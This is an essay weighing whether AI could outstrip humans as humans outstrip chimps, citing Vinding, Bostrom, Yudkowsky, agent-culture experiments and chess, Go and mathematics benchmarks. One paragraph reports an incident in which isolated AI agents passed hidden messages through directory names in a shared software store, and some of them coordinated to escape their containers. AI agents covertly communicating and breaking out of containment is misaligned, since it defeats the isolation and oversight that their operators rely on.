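A threshold may explain how our ancestors left the other apes so far behind, but that doesn't tell us whether machines could do the same to us. Vinding thinks they can't, because of the kind of step our ancestors took. His argument has four premises:

1. The great difference in understanding and power between modern humans and chimps consists of symbolic language and cumulative technology.
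2. In both cases, our ancestors went from having none to having some.
3. Nobody can go from none to some twice.
4. Whatever AI adds to human knowledge and technology will extend something that already exists.

He concludes that AI will not be to humans what humans are to chimps. In one of his examples, chimps get all their energy by digesting food, while humans harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from other sources. Machines might harvest much more, but he calls such gains "merely quantitative".

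Given the evidence on apes, the second premise holds only for a language and a culture that can grow without limit. If anything, this strengthens the argument, because a species whose language and culture can already grow without limit can't make that gain again.

A commenter on a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued that humans made a huge leap when they began to accumulate culture, but that accumulating it slightly faster would not produce a second one. In the commenter's view, early humans built a culture separate from other animals, whereas a slightly better AI would join the human economy, like a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers can easily copy.

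That argument depends on the word "slightly". Others in the discussion replied that the main limits on human learning are biological. People sleep, age and die, and they can't be in two places at once. A machine without these limits might accumulate knowledge many times faster than we do.

### Different first steps

The third premise is true of any ability. A girl can learn to read for the first time only once, but she can still learn to swim. On Earth, photosynthesis evolved long before animals, and animals evolved before brains, and none of these first steps ruled out the next.

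The argument therefore depends on whether AI can only extend what already exists. That is hard to judge, because almost any invention is both a first step and an extension. Writing, which began about 5,000 years ago, was a step from none to some, but it also extended language and technology. If we count it only as an extension, we would have to count almost anything a machine could do as one too, and Vinding would be right by definition.

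His best answer is that language and culture are unusually general. People can talk about any subject and accumulate skills in any field, so a later ability will nearly always have something to build on. People who lack a new ability can also catch up. Adults can learn to write, and they can fly by buying a plane ticket, but no amount of teaching will get a chimp to understand physics.

This suggests that a second leap like the first would need an ability that humans could neither learn nor make up for with tools, which is a stricter test than whether the ability is new.

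### How much is left to understand?

Vinding's main examples of knowledge that people can gain only once are planetary motion and evolution. Astronomers already predict the planets' motion so accurately that little is left to improve, and biologists have already discovered natural selection.

Even planetary motion isn't as safe an example as it seems, because major ideas can remain undiscovered when predictions are already almost right. In the nineteenth century, the best predictions of Mercury's orbit were off by about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly an eightieth of a degree. Einstein removed the error in 1915 with general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The theory improved predictions of the planets only slightly, but it also led physicists to black holes and the expanding universe.

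Other fields are much further from complete:

- **Medicine:** Researchers found the gene that causes Huntington's disease in 1993, but three decades later doctors still couldn't stop the disease.
- **Minds:** Biologists published a wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and for decades afterwards nobody could use it to predict what the worm would do.
- **Engineering:** A bacterium can build a complete copy of itself from sugar and a few salts in about an hour. No factory can do anything similar.

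Vinding could reply that humans lack knowledge in these cases but could understand it if they had it. If a machine found a cure for Huntington's disease, doctors could test it, describe it and use it. A chimp could never recognise a vaccine as a vaccine. This seems right, and it is a real difference between our position and the chimp's.

But it leaves room for an enormous change in what a civilisation can do, because people can have a good theory of something and still be just starting to use it. James Clerk Maxwell published the basic equations of electricity and magnetism in the 1860s, before anyone had built a radio or a computer.

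### When more of the same is enough

Suppose two societies start with the same technology and never share anything. One improves its technology by 2% a year and the other by 3%. After a century, the faster society is about 2.7 times as advanced by this measure. After a thousand years, it is (1.03/1.02)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000 times as advanced, even though neither has crossed a threshold the other hasn't.

Differences much smaller than the one between chimps and humans can decide a war. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 soldiers. Both sides had language and cumulative culture. A difference in degree between AI and humans could therefore matter as much as a difference in kind.

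Vinding's best answer is that two societies usually share something. The slower society could read the other's books and buy its machines, whereas chimps have lived near humans for thousands of years without taking up farming. How far AI could pull ahead would then depend on how much of its knowledge reached people and how quickly they could use it. This is a good reason to expect a smaller gap, unless AI improves faster than people can learn from it.

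Humans may also be bad at judging whether they have taken the last important step. The first people with a full language could have argued, correctly, that nobody would ever go from no language to language again, but they probably couldn't have named writing or science as things they lacked. For the same reason, our failure to think of a missing ability is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such an ability exists, and that if it does, we would fail to think of it nine times out of ten. After failing, we should lower the chance only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.50), or about 47%.

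In Vinding's defence, the same calculation gives no reason to raise the chance above 50% either. People who use the chimp analogy need such a reason, and one past leap is not enough. Humans, unlike any earlier species, can also describe abilities they don't have. We can't sense magnetic fields as some birds do, but we know what the sense is for. So we can go through the abilities that machines have or might soon have and ask how much of each humans already have.

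### Five candidates

The clearest candidate for a second leap is the ability to copy a trained mind exactly. Humans can't do this. Identical twins share their genes but nothing that either has learned. A surgeon's skill is lost when the surgeon dies, and each new surgeon takes just as many years to train. A trained neural network is a file of numbers, which a computer can copy without error. Transmission fidelity is then 1, so nothing is lost however many times the network is copied, and each copy needs only a computer to run on.

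Exact copying is therefore a new first step, though it may matter less than language did. Better copying may once have taken human culture past a threshold, but our culture already has no known limit, so exact copying could make it grow much faster without removing another limit. Copies of one mind also share its blind spots, so they may all make the same mistakes.

**Humans can pool what many minds learn, but only indirectly.** One person has to put the knowledge into words or actions, and everybody else has to study it. Engineers can pool learning more directly when they train a large neural network. They usually run many copies on different texts, average the changes each copy would make to its parameters, and apply the average to all of them. Every copy then learns from what all the others have read. However, companies usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so the copies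 people use do not learn from one another in this way.

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) tried to get a group of models to keep learning from one another. Four different models, with one to four billion parameters each, solved problems separately. A solution could enter their shared memory only if all the other models accepted it, and every model then trained on the stored solutions. The models' average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points.

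The group improved only with the checking. Its average score was 54.8 with checking and 37.8 without, compared with about 41.5 for the original models. Sharing knowledge easily can also spread mistakes. The mixed group also did better than groups of models that were all about the same size, which suggests that copying one good model many times isn't the best way to pool knowledge.

**Speed is a matter of degree.** In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a human mind running on a computer. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. But the speedup applies only to thinking, so a medical trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. People can also partly make up for slower thinking by dividing a problem among themselves, unless each step depends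 on the one before.

**Working memory is also a matter of degree, but it is the candidate most like the difference between chimps and humans.** If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, having room for about four items instead of two or three was enough to make analogies easy. Nothing in their explanation suggests that increases beyond four wouldn't matter too. Some AI models can take in the text of several novels at once, although they don't use every part of it equally well. Humans can write down what they can't keep in mind, but they still have to notice the patterns in what they've written. So a difference of degree in working memory could become a difference in kind.

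**Humans can redesign themselves only a little.** They can study, take medicine and wear glasses, but nobody can add a new layer to their own cortex. Vinding points out that humanity as a whole has long improved itself, because better knowledge leads to better instruments, such as telescopes, which lead to better knowledge. A machine could also redesign the mind that makes these improvements, as AI systems are beginning to do by helping to develop their successors.

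Of these five abilities, only exact copying and direct pooling are clearly absent in humans. Humans can't learn either of them, but they can use machines that have them. A hospital could run a thousand copies of a good diagnostic system, even though no doctor can copy herself. Chimps have never been able to use human abilities for their own purposes in this way. Whether these two abilities pass the stricter test therefore depends on whether people stay in charge of the machines.

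### Talents that no human has

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could also differ from us in quality, not only in speed or numbers. He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

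Bostrom bases part of his case on people who lack one particular talent. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum a simple tune, but may be perfectly normal in other ways. General intelligence doesn't make up for the missing talent, which seems to need specialised circuits in the brain. Bostrom infers that there may be useful talents that no human has, because evolution never produced the circuits for them. He thinks that if humans gained a set of mental modules as valuable as those for complex language, they would become superintelligent.

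Bostrom's suggestion is the best reply to Vinding in principle, because it describes the kind of step that Vinding thinks we have already taken. But Bostrom doesn't say what the new talent would be. Amusia shows that a mind can lack a talent that other minds have, but it doesn't show that all human minds lack an important one. The comparison with language also assumes that language depends on special modules. If humans got language mainly through greater capacity and general learning, we have less reason to think that a missing module limits us now.

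Bostrom also makes a point that favours Vinding. He thinks that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. By the same reasoning, humans belong in the same group if they can build any one of the three. Even if we lack some talents, we may therefore be able to build something that has them. Chimps could never have set out to build a human, so our position is very different from theirs, although it might be no safer.

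### Does AI inherit human culture?

Our ancestors had to develop language and cumulative culture without anyone to learn them from. Language models learned from text that humans wrote, so they started with the results of both.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are a new way for people to use what other people know, like writing, print and markets, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although none of them knows all of it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. *AI as Social Technology* takes the same view, and calls it a "category error" to treat the models as early versions of agents with motives of their own.

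Farrell and colleagues add that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Humans and other animals can explore the world, form new ideas about it and revise them when they get more evidence. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this. But they wrote in March 2025 that existing systems were very far from being able to, and that making large models larger would not change that.

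If this is right, the chimp analogy makes no more sense for today's AI than for a library. Vinding would also be right that AI extends human culture, since AI would be part of that culture.

This still explains well where the models' knowledge comes from, but it is much less convincing as a description of what AI systems do, because some have acted in ways that a library catalogue doesn't. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) describe an incident during evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the names of directories in a shared store of software. Without being instructed to communicate, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of them worked together to find a way out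 of their containers, the closed environments in which they ran.

Every human child inherits a culture, and some grow up to add to it, so inheriting one doesn't limit what a learner can achieve. The more important difference between people and AI models is how much of the culture one learner can absorb. A person may need ten years to become a specialist in one branch of medicine, while one model can learn from texts on medicine, law and engineering together. Humans make up for this by working in teams, so the difference is probably one of degree. But a team finds a connection between two fields only if the right specialists happen to talk to each other.

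AI started with knowledge that humans had already accumulated, so it did not repeat the first leap. How far it can go from there depends partly on whether AI systems can build on one another's discoveries, as humans do.

### Experiments with generations of AI agents

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first experiments on this, using agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agents had to work out a sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in an unknown order, and find a short route between cities whose positions they couldn't fully see. Each generation started with an untrained network. At first it could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but this happened less and less often, and by the end of training it had to manage alone. It got no reward for imitation.

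On the digit task, the second generation did better than a single agent that had trained for the equivalent of five generations. On the route task, the third generation also did better than such an agent, but later generations improved little.

Part of the benefit came from starting afresh, since an agent that trains for a long time tends to settle too early on a mediocre method. Cook and colleagues found that resetting part of an agent's network also helped. But combining resets with learning from earlier generations worked better than either alone, so the agents also gained something from their predecessors.

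In another version, agents first practised with an artificial teacher. On the digit task, agents whose teacher had been too accurate were worse at accumulating knowledge later, apparently because they relied on the teacher too much. A related problem arises in Boyd and Richerson's models, where copying is useful only if somebody has learned something independently.

Language models have the advantage of being able to explain what they know. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had them play a game in which players could give up resources so that others gained more than the givers lost. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation in this experiment increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase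 with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. But the design couldn't rule out that the models had a built-in tendency to change their strategies in one direction, regardless of what had worked before.

The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) had much more freedom. Twenty started on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food and could reproduce. None lived longer than 100 steps, but they could leave written notes that outlasted them. The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps, and used other AI models to judge how new each note was and which earlier notes had influenced it.

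In the main version, the longest chain of notes building on earlier notes was 175 deep on average. The chains were shallow when agents couldn't read existing notes, as one would expect if reading had made the difference. But most notes contained nothing new, and only about 0.2% were highly novel. The notes also didn't clearly help agents survive. Populations lasted about 1,670 steps on average when agents could read the notes and 2,250 when they couldn't, perhaps because the notes gave them more to process. A long chain of documents is therefore weak evidence of cumulative culture unless the later documents are more useful than the earlier ones.

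Eichhorn and colleagues, who include Muthukrishna, measured usefulness directly. They tested 13 models, each in groups of five copies. Every agent had to predict the results of eight unknown mathematical functions and could test each function only eight times. All five agents in a group had the same functions, but nobody told them so. In some runs they had a message board but no instruction to use it. An agent that always guessed the average value would score about 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

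Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.113 and 0.104, while the other models gained little or nothing. Sharing helped because five agents who pool their results have 40 tests of each function instead of eight. When each agent could make 32 tests alone, Sol and Astra gained almost nothing from the board.

Argon seems to have done best because its agents planned together before using up their tests. In one run, an agent asked the others to wait for the first results, and they then divided up the remaining tests. Most agents using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 instead worked alone and posted a summary when they finished. Current models can pool discoveries without instruction, but only some of them do it well. Each run also started from nothing, so the agents could not accumulate knowledge over generations.

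Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested accumulation with 56 small worlds that had hidden rules. In one, an agent had to set two dials to match two lamps and press buttons in the right order, without being told the goal. The names in the worlds were random invented words, so the models couldn't have read about them. A 300-character note could explain any world's rules. The weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with such a note from the designer, and in 0.6% without one.

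Liu compared a single agent that had eight attempts and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that had one attempt each. Each agent in the chain could leave its successor a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight generations, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four attempts, and it lacked between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its memory. In a 2021 study with people, however, chains of players learned unfamiliar video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. The comparison is rough, because the games were different and each person in a chain had two attempts.

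Liu then found that most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Changing agents did no harm by itself, since a chain did as well as the single agent when each newcomer got the complete record of earlier attempts. When each writer could consult that record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Asking writers to record their evidence or revise the old note made little difference. A rule that took several attempts to discover was lost because no single writer had seen enough to work it out.

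More capable models had the same problem in harder worlds, so greater individual ability alone doesn't guarantee good transmission. But AI agents, unlike human teachers, can solve this by handing over everything they have experienced, provided the successor has enough memory to use it.

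## How much of the scale of possible ability do humans cover?

How far AI can pull ahead of us depends partly on how much room there is above the best humans. People who use the chimp analogy often think there is a lot, and that the differences between people are tiny in comparison. Vinding thinks the human range is surprisingly wide.

### The village idiot and Einstein

The narrow view is best known from two diagrams in Yudkowsky (2008), *My Childhood Role Model*. The first shows intelligence as it seems in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end of a line and Einstein at the other. In the second, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of a much longer line. When Yudkowsky showed the second diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved the right-hand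 end for things like a planet-sized computer, though he admits that his examples come from science fiction and aren't evidence.

Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Yudkowsky thinks their brains are very close in design, and much further from a chimp's. But chimps have all three parts too, and the human brain seems to be a scaled-up primate brain, so the shared parts can't show that people are close together and chimps far away.

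The second diagram combines the claims that people's brains differ little in design, that there is far more possible ability above Einstein than between him and the village idiot, and that AI will cross the human range quickly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains the third claim on his blog, Slate Star Codex. If the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, we should distrust forecasts that space the milestones evenly, with AI at mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030.

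### Same design, different performance

The most direct reply comes from Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, published by the research group AI Impacts. Grace accepts that human brains are nearly identical in design but denies that this makes a genius almost as easy to build as an idiot. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can do hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic could repair a slow one in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. Someone who is building a first car from scratch, and has just got it to two miles an hour, may be two centuries away from a rocket car.

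Much of the variation between people may have a similar cause. New harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people carry more of them than others. This would produce a spread of ability no matter how hard the design was to improve.

This is a good objection to inferring fast progress from similar brains. It doesn't show that progress will be slow, and Grace doesn't say it does. It also applies less well to AI today than it did in 2015, because developers can often improve a neural network by making it larger or training it for longer, without a new design.

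AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares people's performance instead of their brains. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Output is an imperfect measure of ability, since a successful researcher also attracts better colleagues and more money. AI Impacts concludes only that the range of human ability seems large compared with the range below it, and leaves open how far ability could extend above it.

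### The argument from chess

In chess, we can estimate how much room there is above the best humans, because players have numerical ratings and the game has a best possible way to play. Vinding gives a beginner a rating of about 300 and puts perfect play at around 3600. The highest human rating so far is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. By these figures, Carlsen was about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfect play, whereas Yudkowsky's diagram would lead us to expect the gap above Carlsen to be the larger one.

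These ratings come from the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. With a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/57, or about 1.7%. In 100 games against a perfect player, Carlsen could expect to score nearly two points, probably from three or four draws. A beginner could expect one point in nearly three million games against Carlsen. Nobody has played those games, so the prediction relies on a long chain of players, each somewhat better than the last.

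### Is perfect play really near 3600?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, reached a similar figure by looking at moves instead of results. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), he used a chess program to judge the moves of players at different levels. The average error per move fell from 0.088 for players rated 2200 to 0.057 for those rated 2700, on a scale based on the value of a pawn. A straight line fitted to the data reaches zero error at a rating of 3571. Regan also points out that if a player rated 2800 can draw even one game in fifty against an opponent, that opponent can't be rated above 3600, because one draw in fifty is an average score of 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points.

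Chess programs have since passed a rating of 3600. The program Lc0 was the first to do so on the Swedish list, with 3610 after 297 games (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023). In November 2026 another group of testers, CCRL, rated the leading program, Stockfish, at about 3650. Ratings are even higher in versions of chess that start with the pieces on shuffled squares. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the program Reckless at 4101 in one such version.

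These ratings come from matches between programs, and nothing keeps them in line with human ratings. If the two were comparable, machines would already play better than perfectly. The Swedish testers last calibrated their ratings against human players in 2000. Banks also gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one shuffled version of chess and 3829 in another, a difference of 264 points.

University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes, gives a newer estimate that doesn't extrapolate from human errors. It suggests that Stockfish 17, with a little randomness in its choice of moves, might score at least 25% against any opponent. If so, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above it, which puts the maximum rating in the 3800s. The notes treat 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. The 25% is a plausible guess, but nobody can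 test it without a perfect player.

Estimates from other methods differ more widely. In a forum discussion, *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan (2016) reports that human players' errors would reach zero at a rating between 3200 and 3400, while their agreement with a program's favourite move would reach 100% only above 5000. The higher figure is misleading because strong programs often prefer different moves from one another.

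Vinding's estimate of 3600 for perfect play is therefore probably too low, but his comparison still holds with a higher figure. If perfect play is rated 3900, Carlsen was about 1,000 points below it, and his expected score against a perfect player falls from 1.7% to about 0.3%. He was still more than twice as far above the beginner as he was below perfect play.

### Draws at the top

A more serious problem is that Elo ratings may understate the differences between very strong players. Most experts believe that chess between two perfect players would end in a draw. If so, a player good enough to avoid losing in most games will score nearly half a point per game, even against an opponent who understands the game much better.

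Suppose a perfect player beats an opponent in one game out of ten and draws the other nine. The perfect player's average score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which corresponds to an Elo gap of only 35 points. If the two replayed every drawn game until somebody won, the perfect player would win every time, and no finite Elo gap would describe the result.

Draws are already very common between the best programs. In Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 and Leela drew 2,196 of 3,000 games, or 73%. Organisers of computer chess tournaments now often choose openings that favour one side, because balanced positions produce too few decisive games. Some enthusiasts prefer to leave draws out of the ratings. One such list, in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, includes 1,157 wins and 46 losses for Stockfish 13. The journalist Frederic Friedel thinks draws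 will stop any player from reaching a rating much above 4000, but this is a personal estimate that he doesn't support with a calculation (Friedel 2026, *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*).

Vinding could answer that superior understanding is of little use in chess if it doesn't win games. That is fair, and the same may be true of some practical tasks. But it means the gap above Carlsen is small partly because of how chess works. In noughts and crosses, any careful child can play perfectly, so no AI could play better. In multiplying ten-digit numbers, a calculator is so far ahead of everyone that the difference between a gifted person and a slow one is negligible.

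### Go has almost no draws

Go is a better test in one respect, because the usual rules add half a point to one side's score, which rules out almost all draws. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months, on top of whatever lead the May version had over Ke Jie.

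DeepMind gave the October version of AlphaGo a rating of 5185, about 1,500 points above Ke Jie's, which was a little over 3600. That is roughly twice the gap Vinding estimates between Carlsen and perfect chess, and even AlphaGo wasn't perfect. The 1,500-point figure is uncertain because it depends mostly on games between different versions of AlphaGo.

Go players also measure differences in skill in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game. In January 2018, Ke Jie lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a two-stone handicap. In December 2019, the former champion Lee Sedol won one of two games against another program, HanDol, with the same handicap. The best programs were therefore about two stones stronger than leading professionals, perhaps somewhat more.

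Even within a single game such as Go, the width of the human range depends on the unit. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, and more than 30 ranks separate a beginner from the strongest amateurs. The human range is therefore far wider than the gap between the best humans and AI when both are measured in stones, but that gap looks much larger in rating points. This is because one stone makes little difference between two beginners, who both make many bigger mistakes, but can decide nearly every game between two experts.

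### How long AI took to cross the human range

Another way to measure the human range is by how long AI took to get from the bottom of it to the top. AI Impacts has estimated this in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a test of recognising what is in a picture. AI Impacts (2020) also gives a figure for the video game StarCraft.

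| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Recognising pictures | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 |

The figure for chess runs from 1957 to 2006. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore ended the period when a program had a higher rating than any human.

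Progress in chess suggests that humans cover a wide range of possible ability. The first complete chess program apparently played at beginner level straight away, so almost all the development time went into getting from the worst human players to the best. Picture recognition suggests a narrow range, since AI took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

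Years aren't a very good unit either, because progress per year depends on how much money and effort people put in. Vinding notes that the computing power of chess machines grew about a millionfold between the first programs that could beat a novice and Deep Blue. Later, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and beat the strongest chess programs after about nine hours of training. A contributor to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* doesn't count this as a fast crossing of the human range, since other programs had reached a low human level decades earlier. But the contributor accepts that AlphaZero's speed may be more relevant to forecasting how quickly more powerful systems will improve.

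Both ways of counting are reasonable. People took decades to invent AlphaZero's method and build its computers, and training then took hours. AI may take years to get from ordinary ability to the best human level in a new field if human researchers have to discover each future improvement, but it could take an afternoon if a single training run is enough.

### From school mathematics to research

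AI crossed the human range in mathematics much faster than in chess. In 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve only about a third of a set of primary-school word problems, even after training on similar ones. Its successors soon reached the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

- **July 2024:** Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28, one point below a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days.
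- **July 2025:** Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limit.
- **July 2026:** Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

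A perfect Olympiad score is far below the top of the human range, since the contestants are teenagers and the organisers know the answers. Research problems are a better test. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof.

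In October OpenAI published solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

AI therefore took about five years to go from struggling with primary-school problems to solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. This is the strongest evidence that the human range is narrow, at least if we measure the range by how long AI takes to cross it.

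The starting date is disputable, however. In 1956, a program called Logic Theorist proved dozens of theorems from a famous logic textbook. AI Impacts starts its count for chess with the first competent programs, and if we start with Logic Theorist in the same way, mathematics took 70 years. The language models also learned from textbooks and papers by mathematicians of every level, so they didn't have to reach those levels unaided.

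Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's. But he added that it had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is slower than he had expected, but faster than in chess, where AI took decades to cross the human range.

### Paid work

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers. The Remote Labor Index covers messier work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the index, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

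Such a large gain in 13 months is also evidence that the human range is narrow, but it is less clear evidence than the results in mathematics. An agent could score 41.3% by doing excellent work on two projects out of five and useless work on the others, or by doing work that is always close to the professional standard, so the score doesn't measure how close the agent is to a professional's ability. The index also compares AI with competent professionals, not with the best person in each field. AI hasn't yet reached even their level, since its work still falls short on most of the projects.

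### Is there a single scale?

Some philosophers reject the scale itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop an argument by Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to decide how much each counts.

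Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in practical planning, while a person scores 50 in both. If the two skills count equally, the machine leads 55 to 50. If planning counts for 60%, the person leads 50 to 48. Neither weighting is wrong, so which of them is more intelligent depends on the weighting we choose.

A single scale works better for comparing people than for comparing AI with people, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. AI doesn't have to follow this pattern. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human abilities "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman insight and surprising errors even within one field. An image-recognition program can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle and still be very good at recognising images, much as a person can fall for an optical illusion and still have good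 eyesight. Results from 2026 fit this description well. AI got full marks at the Olympiad and solved open research problems, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed to match a professional on nearly 60% of ordinary freelance jobs.

The objection is weaker against AI that does better than the best humans at everything. Such an AI would come out ahead however we weighted different abilities, so we wouldn't need a single scale to call it more capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will get that far, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as minds and machines work differently. But smarter-than-human AI only has to be better at nearly all mental work, so a few remaining human strengths wouldn't rule it out.

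Even then, we could say that the machine was ahead but not how far ahead, because the size of the lead would still depend on the weights. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's diagram, which is about distances. It is also a problem for any attempt to refute the diagram with chess ratings, which measure distance in only one game.

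## Could a smarter mind be beyond human understanding in principle?

A machine might be so far ahead of us that we couldn't understand it, even if nobody can measure how far. Urban expects this of a machine two steps above us. Vinge, replying to comments on his forecast, assumed that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinding disagrees, because humans already have physics, economics and sciences of the mind, which apply to machines too. Part of this disagreement comes from the word "understand", which can mean at least five things.

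### What a chimp knows about a zookeeper

| Kind of understanding | What a chimp might know about its keeper | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what general kind of system it is | That she is an animal whose brain controls what she does | No |
| Knowing its goals | That she wants to open a door, or is saving for a house | Only the simplest goals |
| Checking its results | That she has cracked a nut, or that her vaccine works | Only the simplest results |
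| Following its reasoning | Why she washes her hands before cutting fruit | Hardly at all |
| Predicting its particular actions | That she will bring a bucket of food at four o'clock | Often, if they are routine |

A chimp is best at predicting a human's actions, which is where we would expect the most trouble with a smarter machine. It knows nothing about what kind of system a human is, while we already know a good deal about what kind of system a computer is. So our position would differ from the chimp's even if we understood just as little overall.

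A mind can also be understandable even if we can't predict it. Most of us understand our friends without knowing exactly what they will say next.

### A computer the size of a star

The economist Robin Hanson disputes a claim that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". In a passage that Vinding quotes, he argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Once a mind can think abstractly, he says, how well it understands another mind's general nature depends mostly on how much it knows about minds. Humans have been gathering such knowledge through computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals, so Hanson expects us to understand much about many possible minds, including some far more capable than our own.

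The writer and technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, considers the extreme case of a computer built around an entire star and perhaps linked to others across the galaxy. Physics limits how much it could compute, and the speed of light limits how fast such computers could exchange messages. Naam adds that its resources would be finite, so game theory and evolutionary theory lead us to expect the patterns of information inside it to compete, with some becoming parasites and others forming partnerships.

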